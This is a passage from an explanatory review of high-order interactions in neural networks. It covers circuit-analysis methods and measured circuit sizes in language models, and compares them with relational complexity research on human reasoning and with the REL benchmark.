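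In *Fast and Simplex*, Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025) limited the method to nearby text to reduce computation. For each position, one key came from a window of 512 positions and the other from a window of 32, and only every fourth layer used the new attention. They compared it with ordinary attention in language models of three sizes, trained on the same number of tokens. The table gives the change in loss on tests of mathematics (GSM8k), general knowledge (MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro) and programming (MBPP). Negative numbers are improvements.

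| Parameters active per token | GSM8k | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +0.79% | +0.19% | −0.01% | +0.88% |
| 2 billion | −1.51% | −1.19% | −0.71% | −1.00% |
| 3.5 billion | −2.27% | −1.06% | −2.15% | −0.45% |

Triple attention didn't help the smallest model, and it reduced the loss of the larger ones by up to about 2%. Roy and colleagues also estimate that loss falls faster with model size under triple attention, with exponents 7% to 20% higher. Each estimate comes from a line fitted to only three points, and on two of the four tests the improvement was smaller at 3.5 billion parameters than at 2 billion. The modest gains suggest that ordinary transformers already handle most of the triples that matter in these tests, or that the useful triples lie outside the attention window.

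### High orders that networks do learn

Networks can still learn high orders despite these obstacles. The transformers in Hahn and Rofin's experiments learned parity on short inputs, although the reported results exclude failed runs. Transformers also learn parity well when it depends on only a few of many inputs. Older recurrent networks, which read one input at a time and update a running state, learn parity easily and apply it correctly to longer inputs. The image networks that fitted wrong labels are further evidence that training can produce high orders when fitting the data requires them.

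Tabular data may also favor larger combinations. Training toward large contexts improved the fit to the training data on tables but not on images. One reason may be that large contexts are at less of a disadvantage when there are fewer inputs. Under the learning-strength formula in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, the largest context has 1/11 of the learning strength of the smallest for a table with 12 features, compared with 1/255 for an image of 256 patches. These results concern context size, so they don't show which orders the networks used.

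Depth makes high orders much easier to represent. Rende and colleagues studied a simplified form of attention whose weights don't depend on the input, with a squaring step between layers. Each added layer doubles the number of input words a product can contain, so n layers can represent interactions among up to 2^(n−1) words. Their own figure is one higher because they also count the predicted word. Three layers are enough for four input words, and eleven would be enough for 1,024. However, the networks in their experiments still learned the higher orders last.

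Written intermediate steps help even more. To find the parity of a long string, a model can write down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, so that each answer depends only on the previous answer and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step stays below a fixed limit however long the string is. When they trained a transformer to write out these steps, its solutions remained robust for strings of about 300 bits.

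When a model writes out its steps, the measured order depends on what the researcher masks. If the model rewrites its steps after each change to the string, the final answer is still a parity of all 300 bits. If the researcher leaves the written steps in place and masks only bits of the original string, the final answer depends only on the last bit, because the second-to-last step already contains the parity of the other 299.

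## How many internal components act jointly

To find out how many components of a network work together to produce an answer, researchers treat the components, instead of the words, as the variables. The score v(S) is then the model's output with the components in S working normally and the rest disabled.

### Removing and restoring components

Researchers disable, or ablate, a component by replacing its activity with zero, with its average over many texts, or with its activity on a similar prompt that has a different answer. For example, GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Alice" gives a corrupted prompt in which "Mary" is no longer the obvious answer. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) takes replacements from corrupted prompts because zeros can push a network into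 states it never normally enters. Masked inputs that look unlike the training data cause the same problem.

Patching copies activity from one run into another, in either of two directions. Noising starts from the normal run and inserts corrupted activity. For a component i, it measures v(N) − v(N∖{i}), where N is the set of all components. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores normal activity, so it measures v({i}) − v(∅). When the variables are words, OR effects and AND effects use the same two starting points.

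A component's output feeds into later components, so disabling it also changes their activity. To study one direct connection, or edge, researchers change only what one component receives from another. Senthil Kumar counts 2,041 possible edges in GPT-2 small and 43,993 in Qwen3-4B, treating each attention head and each block of neurons as one component.

### Tests of a circuit

A circuit C should reproduce the behavior without the rest of the network, and the behavior should disappear without C. Arora and colleagues measure these two properties as

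faithfulness = [v(C) − v(∅)] / [v(N) − v(∅)]

completeness = [v(N∖C) − v(∅)] / [v(N) − v(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. "Interpretability in the Wild" (2022), which traced GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, used a stricter definition of completeness that required the circuit and the full network to respond alike after any subset of the circuit is removed from both. The circuit had 26 heads and therefore about 67 million subsets, so the paper tested only a sample.

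A circuit is minimal if no smaller subset of it is faithful enough. To prove this directly, researchers have to test every subset. A circuit of 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, and one of 400 edges has 2⁴⁰⁰.

### Size, fan-in and order

None of these tests gives the order of the components' joint effect. Consider a circuit with six components. A and B feed P, which is active only when both of them are. C and D feed Q in the same way. P and Q each add 1 to the score, so if each letter is 1 when its component is in place and 0 otherwise,

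v = ABP + CDQ

The circuit's size is six. Its largest fan-in is two, because no component takes input from more than two others. The order is three, because the score contains two separate three-way interactions, one among A, B and P and one among C, D and Q.

Order can be far higher or far lower than fan-in. In a chain of ten components that each read only the one before, the fan-in is one, but removing any component stops the signal, so the order is ten. If a component that is never removed adds up the outputs of 100 others, the fan-in is 100 but the order is one.

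Fan-in is the closest of the three to the psychologists' measure, which depends on the most complex single step, but it gives only an upper limit on how many inputs interact. Arora and colleagues kept about 100,000 edges among their 1,000 highest-ranked neurons to reach a faithfulness above 80% on subject–verb agreement. If all 1,000 neurons remained, each had about 100 incoming edges on average. But a Llama neuron passes one weighted sum of its inputs through a smooth nonlinear function, then multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. This multiplication alone produces only pairwise interactions. Higher-order interactions come from the nonlinear function and from the rescaling of activity between layers, and they may be weak.

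### Two heads that do the same job

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, can each produce a behavior alone. The score is 1 with A, with B or with both, and 0 with neither. The dividends are

d(A) = 1, d(B) = 1, d(A,B) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1

Removing A from the intact network removes every dividend that contains A. These are 1 and −1, which sum to 0, so the score does not change. The same is true of B. A researcher who ablates heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both destroys the behavior. Restoring A to a network with neither head raises the score by 1, so denoising can reveal A's effect.

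If three heads are interchangeable, removing any two also has no effect. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, so the compute needed to search for redundant groups rises quickly with group size. In real models, redundant heads often aren't fully interchangeable. Senthil Kumar notes that the 2022 circuit has three heads that copy the right name to the output and eight backup heads, which mostly take over when researchers ablate those three.

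In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) measured a clear case of redundancy in Llama-3.1-8B. Six neurons in six layers make words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". The researchers tested all 64 combinations of these neurons on 100 prompts, with nearly all the other neurons in those layers disabled. They recorded the KL divergence from the model's normal prediction, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they match.

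| Neurons in place | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All but the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons | 0.65 |
| All but the layer-14, layer-5 and layer-12 neurons | 2.20 |
| Layer-14 and layer-5 neurons only | 0.07 |
| Layer-14 neuron only | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron alone closes 86% of the gap between none and all six neurons, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. If the score is the negative of the divergence, the interaction between the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons is about −0.58 when the other four are in place. Shilov and colleagues describe the group as redundant voting, in which the neurons have unequal influence and can partly replace one another.

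### AND, OR and ADDER edges

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort the edges of a circuit by patching in both directions. They first build a one-layer network with two heads, whose outputs feed a component that behaves in one of three ways. The last two columns of the table show the results of patching only the first head.

| Gate | Neither head | First only | Second only | Both | Noising the first | Denoising the first |
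|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

Noising therefore finds AND and ADDER edges, and denoising finds OR and ADDER edges. Chen and colleagues find one circuit with each method, then label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

They combined this idea with three existing search methods. ACDC tries removing edges one after another and keeps those whose removal changes the output enough. EAP uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect while all the others are in place. EdgePruning learns which edges to keep. In the small OR network, the usual noising versions of ACDC and EdgePruning found one of the two edges, while EAP found neither. Once ACDC removes one edge, the other becomes necessary, so the search order determines which one it keeps.

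The full experiments used GPT-2 small on three tasks:

- completing the sentence about Mary and John
- continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year
- continuing "Many girls insulted" with "themselves"

Removing a circuit found with both directions damaged the behavior more than removing one of equal size found by noising alone, at sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. When Chen and colleagues repeated EdgePruning with different random starts to find 1,000-edge circuits for the Mary and John task, two noising circuits differed by about 90 more edges, on average, than two combined circuits. With ACDC or EdgePruning, the two approaches found about equally faithful circuits. A circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate to be faithful, so we can't tell from faithfulness alone whether it is missing the alternatives.

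The proportions of the three types depended on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, EAP found far fewer OR edges, and EdgePruning found mostly ADDER edges and few of the other types. These proportions don't measure how much of GPT-2's processing is joint. They also depend on the procedure, because Chen and colleagues match the sizes of the noising and denoising circuits. If the two circuits are exactly the same size, the number of edges found only in one equals the number found only in the other, so the AND and OR counts must be equal regardless of how the network works.

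With ACDC, AND gates usually joined attention heads with different functions. For example, heads that continue a repeated pattern needed input from both heads that detect repeated words and heads that attend to the previous word. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function. ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output, which suggests that much of the circuit works by adding up contributions.

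The labels don't give the order of a gate, because four AND edges into one component could form one group of four or two separate pairs. Changing one edge at a time would also miss a majority vote among three components, because removing one leaves a majority in place and restoring one to an empty circuit doesn't create a majority.

### Interactions among attention heads

ProxySPEX can look for interactions of any form because it doesn't assign edges to gates in advance. Butler and colleagues applied it to three groups of 96 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32. For each group, they ran the model with 5,000 random subsets of the heads and recorded its accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. In this experiment, interactions grew with depth, mostly among heads in the same layer.

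The ablation procedure may have created some of these interactions. When Butler and colleagues removed heads from a layer, they scaled up the combined output of the rest to compensate. In a layer with two heads that each contribute 1, the total is 2 with both in place and still 2 with only one, because the remaining head's output is doubled. The heads appear redundant, with an interaction of 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2, even though their contributions are additive. With 32 heads per layer and about half in place, this distortion is much smaller. Scoring each answer only as right or wrong also adds interactions, because two small changes can together alter a result that neither alters alone. Both effects are present at every depth, so they don't readily explain why interactions grew in later layers.

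Butler and colleagues used the fitted function, which includes interactions among heads, to choose which heads to keep when pruning, then measured accuracy on the other 111 questions. In all three layer groups, the pruned models were more accurate than those chosen by a regression on single heads or the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions among heads therefore affect accuracy on new questions. The plotted results don't separate pairs from larger groups, so they don't show how many heads act together.

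### Sizes of known circuits

Most circuit studies report the circuit's size, which varies widely. The 2022 circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads. The agreement circuit that Arora and colleagues traced in Llama 3.1 8B in January 2026 has about 100 to 200 neurons.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, which has about 131,000 neurons. The test phrases have a second noun before the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet". Ten neurons respond to a plural subject, one attention head carries that information to the end of the phrase, and eight neurons there adjust the choice of verb.

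Yao and colleagues measure the model's preference for the right verb as a difference in log probability, which is normally 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activity with its average reduces the preference to 0.76, so they call the circuit 78% necessary. To test sufficiency, they insert the circuit's activity from the sentence with the opposite subject. This moves the preference from 3.48 to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to the −3.48 that the opposite sentence produces.

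The head affects agreement almost entirely through a single direction in its activity. Ten neurons feed the head, but its output for this task is close to a single value, so the circuit's size greatly overstates how many separate values the last stage has to combine. Yao and colleagues don't regard the circuit as the complete mechanism, because another head and neurons at the preposition also carry information about grammatical number.

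Training can also produce smaller circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Averaged over 20 simple tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same training performance.

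One of these circuits closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and nine edges, where a node is a neuron or a single channel through which a component reads or writes. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit works correctly only if the head receives both signals, so the two neurons have a joint effect.

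Another circuit from Gao and colleagues uses seven nodes and four edges to determine whether a nested list should close with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Every preceding token affects the average, so a small circuit can produce high-order interactions among inputs. Gao and colleagues predicted from this design that long lists would dilute the average and cause errors. The prediction held, including in ordinary models of similar ability.

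*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits neuron activity instead of weights. In its five-layer model, trained on children's stories, only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at a time. The researchers looked for the neurons behind individual predictions, such as "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". In 14 of 15 further examples, at most 50 neurons were enough to give the predicted word at least 95% of its normal probability, and the median was 12.

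Shilov and colleagues searched for small groups of neurons that a language model reuses across many texts. They connected neurons that were often important for the same predictions in a graph, divided the graph into groups, and tested the groups on about ten million new prompts. A group passed if removing it substantially changed the prediction and disabling nearly all other neurons in the tested layers preserved the prediction.

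For 10.3% of prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons passed the test in at least one layer. For 6.7%, a group of at most 16 was enough. In a smaller comparison, groups passed for 9.9% of prompts, and groups with shuffled members passed for 2.9%, so some groups pass only because the test is lenient. Prompts without a passing group may still depend on a few neurons that the search missed.

| Source | Behavior and model | Unit | Size | Test result |
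|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 circuit | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Head | 26 | – |
| Arora and colleagues | Agreement, Llama 3.1 8B | Neuron at one token position | About 200 | Near-perfect faithfulness |
| Yao and colleagues | Agreement, Pythia-1B | Neuron or head | 18 neurons, 1 head | 83% sufficient, 78% necessary |
| Gao and colleagues | Closing strings, weight-sparse model | Neuron or channel | 12 nodes, 9 edges | Near-perfect on the task |
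| Korznikov and colleagues | One prediction, activity-sparse model | Neuron | Median 12 | At least 95% of normal probability in 14 of 15 cases |
| Shilov and colleagues | "An" before a vowel, Llama-3.1-8B | Neuron | 6, plus 4 that are nearly always important | Median KL divergence of 0.053 |

These sizes can't be ranked because a head does far more computation than a neuron, and the explanations differ in scope. Korznikov and colleagues explain one sentence at a time, while Yao and colleagues explain a whole class of sentences. The six neurons for "an" replace only the other neurons in their own six layers at the last position, and the rest of the model works normally.

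Even neurons are not a fixed unit. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary block of neurons to imitate one of their sparse blocks, and each ordinary neuron ended up mixing about 150 of the sparse block's neurons.

### Training a model to use a smaller circuit

Senthil Kumar starts with an existing model and trains it to concentrate one behavior in fewer edges. Each round ranks the remaining edges by their estimated effect and removes up to 30% of the weakest. It then trains a small set of added weights so that the reduced circuit's output matches the original model's. If accuracy falls by more than 0.05, or if perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rises by more than 5% on unrelated text, the procedure undoes the round and tries removing fewer edges.

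The tests covered four behaviors in eight models. The condensed circuits were smaller than those from a standard search of the unchanged model in 30 of the 32 combinations, on average by a factor of 8.1. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, condensation left 24 heads, 17 of which have known roles in the 2022 circuit. The circuit found by searching the unchanged model needed 61 heads for the same accuracy.

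A standard search of the original model usually ranked the condensed circuits' edges among the important ones, so the circuits aren't arbitrary. But the training does change the model. The trained model chose the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test examples, and its perplexity on an unseen text collection was a median of 9% higher. Training to remove edges probably also removes redundancy. For example, the condensed indirect-object circuit lacks three of the eight backup heads. A small condensed circuit therefore shows that a few edges can produce the behavior, but the original model may have relied on more.

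Senthil Kumar also removed every pair of edges from circuits in 48 training runs and compared the joint damage with the sum of the separate damages. Every circuit contained at least one interacting pair. This is almost unavoidable in a small circuit, because if removing either of two edges reduces accuracy to chance, removing both can't do twice as much damage, so the pair must interact. As with pairs of image patches in large contexts, the test can't distinguish a pair from a larger group.

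In circuits of at most eight edges, usually every edge was necessary. In matched circuits from the unchanged models, the median share of necessary edges was zero, because removing any single edge usually lowered accuracy by less than 0.05. Those circuits could combine many small additive effects or contain redundant paths, and ablating one edge at a time can't distinguish these cases.

### Product terms between learned features

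A sparse autoencoder makes interactions hard to see for a different reason. It is a separate network that rewrites activity x inside a model as a sum of learned features, only a few of which are active at once:

x ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is the pattern it adds. Each feature adds its pattern regardless of which others are active, so the formula has no interactions between features. PolySAE, a sparse autoencoder from February 2026, adds explicit interactions through product terms such as fᵢfⱼdᵢⱼ, which contribute only when both features are active.

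An ordinary autoencoder could represent the same activity with an extra feature that responds to the combination. Whether two features interact therefore depends on which features the autoencoder has learned, much as the order of an input interaction depends on the basis. Learned features may also differ from the network's own units. Korznikov and colleagues trained a standard sparse autoencoder on their model, where the true units are known. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's output pattern and the closest learned pattern was only 0.47. A product term also describes activity at just one point in the network, so researchers still have to remove the features separately and together to find out whether the combination affects the model's answer.

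### Testing every subset

Researchers have tested every subset of some real circuits, but only small ones. Senthil Kumar tested 5,952 combinations across 19 condensed circuits, with a limit of 13 edges per circuit. A 13-edge circuit has 8,192 subsets, more than that total, so the largest circuit tested completely had at most 12 edges. Eleven of the 19 circuits were exactly minimal. Across all 19, the smallest subset that preserved the behavior had three to nine edges. In the worst case, training left 12 edges when three were enough.

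A minimal circuit of nine edges may not be a nine-way interaction, because some of its edges may simply follow one another, as in the chain of ten components. Subsets of its edges may also have partial effects. Senthil Kumar's test checks whether each subset stays close to full accuracy, so a subset that preserves half the behavior counts as a failure, even though it would lower the dividend of the whole group.

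Besides the six neurons for "an", Shilov and colleagues tested every subset of neurons within each of three other groups in Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the size of each effect. Nine neurons detect a plural "-s", another nine control whether "is" or "are" follows "there", and seven copy a name from earlier in the text. In the copying group, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, whereas no single neuron for "an" was essential. The 512 measurements for each nine-neuron group are enough to compute every dividend up to order nine, within the layers tested.

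Testing every subset of a circuit's edges is much harder in unchanged models. Senthil Kumar did this for condensed circuits, but the smallest equally accurate circuit in an unchanged model had 68 edges. At a million tests per second, checking all its subsets would take about nine million years.

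## How many things people and language models can relate at once

People find it hard to follow joint effects among many variables, and psychologists have tried to measure the limit. In 1998, Graeme Halford of the University of Queensland and two colleagues proposed that human reasoning is limited by how much a person must combine in one step.

### Relational complexity theory

Halford and colleagues define the complexity of a mental process as the number of interacting variables a person must represent at once to carry it out. If you choose a restaurant by how much money you have, you relate two variables, the money and the choice. If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more when you have plenty of money, you relate three. Hunger might add a fourth, by making you extravagant except when you are really poor. The four numbers in a proportion such as 4/8 = 12/24 also form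 a four-variable relation, because any three determine the fourth.

Even a short task can be complex in this sense. "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" has only nine words, but readers have to assign three people to five roles (the subjects of three verbs and the objects of two). They can't settle any of these roles until they reach the end.

The estimate of the human limit came mostly from research on memory. George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can handle about seven chunks, which are units of any size, such as a digit or a word. Later experiments lowered the figure, because people recalled items in groups of about three and usually processed four at once when they scanned a display. Halford and colleagues treat each chunk as a value of one variable, so they infer that people can relate about four variables. They also asked 30 academic staff and graduate students to name the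 most complex statistical interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way. A three-way interaction has three causes and an outcome, so the most common answer also suggests a limit of four variables, although the participants were only judging their own ability.

Psychologists still disagree about how many chunks working memory can hold. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes an exchange between Nelson Cowan, who argued for four, and Juan Pascual-Leone, who thought this might be too low because it counted only the facts people hold in mind, not the procedures they apply to them. Including the procedures could bring the total closer to seven. Cowan replied that the tasks behind the higher figure give people enough time to rehearse and group the items. The human number depends on what one counts, just as the order of a network's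 interactions depends on the choice of building blocks.

Halford and colleagues explain the limit with a model of how neurons might store a relation. The model represents each thing, and the relation itself, as a list of n numbers. A separate unit stores each product of one number from every list, so a relation among k things needs n^(k+1) units. With lists of ten numbers, that is 1,000 units for two things, 100,000 for four and a million for five. They call the limit soft because the number of units rises steeply but has no fixed ceiling.

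People get around the limit by grouping variables or by working in steps. A speedometer turns distance and time into one number, so a driver can reason about speed without thinking about either. But to work out how speed changes when distance grows and time shrinks, the driver has to treat distance and time separately again.

### Objections and replies

*Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective* is Halford and colleagues' reply to comments from other researchers. They say most of the commentators accepted the measure but disputed how to apply it.

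Pascual-Leone objected that grouping variables and working in steps are loopholes in the theory. If people do well on a task that the theory rates as too complex, a defender can always say they must have grouped the variables. Halford and colleagues replied that variables that interact can't be handled separately, and that their test of splitting and rejoining a relation is an objective way to find out whether variables interact. The researchers had also predicted the effects of complexity on several tasks before observing them, including one in which children judge whether a scale will balance. Their reply is a good answer for tasks whose mental steps psychologists already understand, but for a new task, two researchers could propose different steps and arrive at different complexities.

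John Sweller, who studies mental load in learning, argued that tasks with the same structure must have the same complexity. One of his examples shows why Halford and colleagues disagreed. Suppose five days after the day before yesterday is Friday. What day is tomorrow? The puzzle is easy as an equation. If Sunday is 1, Friday is 6 and tomorrow is x, then x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6. Each step relates only two numbers and a result, and the answer is 4, or Wednesday. The version with days is hard because people have to grasp the whole structure before they can find the steps.

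Researchers also disagreed about how people make inferences such as "A beats B and B beats C, so A beats C." Margaret Chalmers and Brendan McGonigle argued that people don't need to combine the two facts. After training on neighboring pairs, animals and people tend to choose B over D even though they haven't seen that pair. Halford and colleagues accepted this finding but attributed it to learned preferences for individual items. They described another study in which children saw pairs of colored blocks, worked out the relative positions of B and D, and then placed C. Among children who had placed B and D correctly, 42% of four-year-olds and 95% of six-year-olds also placed C correctly, which suggests that the older children had built the whole sequence.

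John Anderson and colleagues measured complexity by counting the symbols in an equation. Halford and colleagues compared two sets of five-symbol problems. In one set, such as x + 4 = 7 and x + 3 = 8, both numbers vary from problem to problem. In the other, such as x + 1 = 7 and x + 1 = 5, only the total varies. They counted three variables in the first set and two in the second, because a number that never changes isn't a variable. Similarly, words that stay in place throughout a measurement don't add to interaction order.

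In a comment, Tony Plate pointed to network designs that attach each thing to its role and compress the result into a list of fixed length. Halford and colleagues agreed that such designs can represent and retrieve relations if they have a suitable memory, but doubted that they captured human grouping. The steep growth in units is clearly a feature of the Halford model and not of every network that relates several things.

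### The 2005 experiment

In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain tested the limit directly. They showed bar graphs of invented data on everyday topics to 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in interpreting such data. The participants completed sentences to describe the interactions in the graphs.

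One topic was cakes. If people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones by 2 points when the cakes are chocolate and by 5 points when they are carrot, the difference of 3 is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavor. If that difference is 3 for iced cakes but 1 for plain cakes, there is also a three-way interaction of 2. A fourth variable can be whether the cake is rich or low in fat. Each variable had two values, so the number of bars doubled with each added variable, from four for a two-way interaction to 32 for a five-way interaction. The interactions are calculated in the same way as Harsanyi dividends, using bar heights instead of masked scores.

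These problems are hard to split up because the effect of each variable depends on all the others, so a description based on only some of them would be wrong. The participants also had no ready-made groupings for the invented data. To separate the effect of complexity from that of the amount of material, the researchers compared one three-way interaction with two separate two-way interactions, using eight bars in total for each. They also compared one four-way interaction with two separate three-way interactions, using 16 bars in total for each.

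Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and performance on five-way interactions was no better than chance. Confidence also fell, and *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) quotes participants who said "I kept losing information" and "I just lost track" after the harder problems. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warned that overloaded workers may simplify a task and make the wrong decision as a result. A person checking a neural network could make the same mistake by looking only at pairwise interactions.

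The 1998 and 2005 studies both give a limit of four, but they count differently. In 1998 the outcome was one of the four variables, so the limit corresponds to a third-order interaction. In 2005 the limit was a fourth-order interaction, with the outcome separate from the four variables. The wording of the 2005 problems may explain the difference, because it encouraged participants to treat "prefer fresh to frozen" as a single thing, which merges the outcome with one variable and leaves three others to relate to it. The human limit is therefore a third- or fourth-order interaction, depending on how people group what they see.

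In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, Du and Sun (2022) gave a version of the task to 86 students who knew little about statistical interactions. After examples and practice, the students attempted two problems of each kind, each with four possible answers. The percentages below are calculated from the numbers of students who got both, one or neither right.

| Problem | Bars | Correct | Average time |
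|---|---|---|---|
| Two two-way interactions | 8 | 92% | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 8 | 84% | 36 seconds |
| Two three-way interactions | 16 | 84% | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 16 | 72% | 65 seconds |

Two three-way interactions took longer than one, but the students were equally accurate. This fits the theory, in which the most complex step matters more than the amount of material. However, the 16-bar problems always came later, so the students may have benefited from practice. Accuracy on four-way interactions was lower but, even for beginners, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. Du and Sun did not test five-way interactions, so the evidence that people perform at chance level on them comes only from the 30 participants in 2005.

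Du and Sun also asked 220 students to sort letters into a sequence using statements such as "B < G" and "G > K". The average score was 9.66 out of 10 with three letters and 9.52 with four. The extra letter made little difference, probably because students could place the letters one at a time.

### REL and language models

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) applies the idea to language models using REL, a set of generated problems in algebra, biology and chemistry. The paper defines relational complexity as the smallest number of independent things a solver must represent at once for one step of reasoning. A separate measure, operand complexity, is the difficulty of working out what those things are. For example, comparing the chemical formulas of two molecules and finding their largest shared structure both relate two things, but the shared structure is harder to find.

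The study tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2, which were leading models at the end of 2025. In the algebra problems, the models chose the missing number in a grid from eight answers, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The last three tasks in the table used three-dimensional grids.

| Rule for the missing number | Complexity in REL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same as every other number | 1 | Almost perfect |
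| Previous number plus a fixed amount | 2 | Almost perfect |
| The value missing from a row of n different values | n | Claude and Gemini about 12% at n = 30 |
| Plus or minus the sum of the rest of a row of n | n | GPT-5.2 21% at n = 9, the others at chance |
| Sum of four earlier numbers | 4 | 56–64% on small grids, 77–87% on large ones |
| Sum of five earlier numbers | 5 | 41–50% on small grids, 53–64% on large ones |
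| Sum of the neighbors, keeping the remainder after division by 7 | 6 | About 12% at every size |

The last three rows resemble the human results, with falling accuracy at four and five and chance performance at six. But the models also had to discover the rule, and a rule with more inputs has more possible forms. Larger grids contain more examples of the rule, which would explain why accuracy rose with grid size while complexity stayed the same. The last rule also uses a remainder, unlike the two above it, so the extra variable can't be the only reason for the drop to chance.

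REL's complexity also differs from the psychologists' measure. Halford and colleagues count the variables in the hardest step of the easiest method. A person can add a row of nine numbers two at a time, so no step relates more than two numbers and their sum, but REL gives this task a complexity of nine. Because the sum is additive, it also has no high-order interactions. The remainder task does have an irreducible combination of six inputs, since knowing any five of them gives no information about the answer, but a person can still do it in easy steps by keeping a running total.

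In the biology problems, a model received genetic sequences and an evolutionary tree, and had to identify the groups of organisms that had independently evolved the same short pattern. Complexity was the number of groups in the answer. Average accuracy fell from 35% with four groups to 1% with 25. To test other explanations, the study fitted a regression for each model that also included the length of the sequences, the length of the prompt, the relative length of the pattern and the distance between the groups. The number of groups uniquely explained 24% of the explainable variance for Claude, 32% for Gemini and 44% for GPT-5.2, more than any other factor.

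But an answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly the right groups. A model that judged each group separately, and was right about each one 77% of the time, would get all four right in 35% of cases and all 25 right in 0.1%. The scoring rule alone could produce a decline even steeper than the measured one, even if the model had no difficulty relating many things at once. The regression can't separate the two explanations, because the number of groups to relate is also the number to list.

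The chemistry problems give better evidence that the amount of input is not the main source of difficulty. One task asked whether all the molecules in a list had the same formula. REL assigns it a complexity of two, since a solver can check each molecule in turn against a shared formula. Accuracy rose from 56% with five molecules to 71% with 50. Average accuracy was 65.7%, compared with an average score of 38.1% for finding the largest shared structure, which REL also rates at two. In the most complex task, models were given molecules with the same formula and had to list the missing members of the family. They found 26.0% of them on average. These three averages use different scoring methods, and the first comes from yes-or-no questions, so the gaps between them don't measure the effect of complexity.

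Letting the models write longer answers, up to 16,384 tokens, raised accuracy by only 2% to 3% on two of the algebra tasks and hardly changed the chemistry results. Even with a standard chemistry toolkit, the models found only 9.4% of the missing molecules. The study concludes that relating many things is a persistent weakness, but its results support the narrower claim that these models often failed on problems with many parts even when a simple step-by-step method existed.

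### Failing a task with high-order interactions

A model can fail at relating many things even when its scores contain high-order interactions, because accuracy measures only whether an answer is right, and wrong answers also involve interactions. GPT-4o mini's wrong answer to the altered trolley problem came from a fourth-order interaction, and image networks that memorized wrong labels used higher-order interactions for the mislabeled images than for correctly labeled ones.

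Conversely, a model that adds up a row of numbers perfectly has an output with only first-order effects, even though the task has a high complexity in REL. Low accuracy on REL is therefore not evidence that language models lack high-order interactions, and finding such interactions wouldn't show that a model can reason about many variables.

### Whether the human limit applies to a network's order

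Relational complexity and interaction order both count the variables in a combination that can't be reduced to smaller ones. They match closely in one situation, when a researcher shows a reader the 16 masked scores for four words and asks how the words interact. The reader then faces nearly the same problem as participants in the 2005 study, with words in place of variables and scores in place of bars. Five words give 32 scores, and most readers probably couldn't work out the interaction.

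However, readers rarely need to work from the scores. "The alarm sounds only if all six switches are closed" describes a sixth-order interaction, and nobody finds it hard to understand. A person can check the switches one at a time and needs to remember only whether all of them have been closed so far. The interactions between cake variables were harder because they had no such rule to summarize them. A high order is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless one also knows the form of the interaction. (Understanding why a network responds to those six particular inputs is another matter.)

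The human limit also applies only to deliberate reasoning. Halford and colleagues exempt vision, which they consider a specialized system with a much higher capacity. Someone who recognizes a horse doesn't consciously relate the patches of the image, so comparing an image classifier's interaction order with a limit of four compares perception in the network with reasoning in people. Reading a familiar sentence is also largely automatic.

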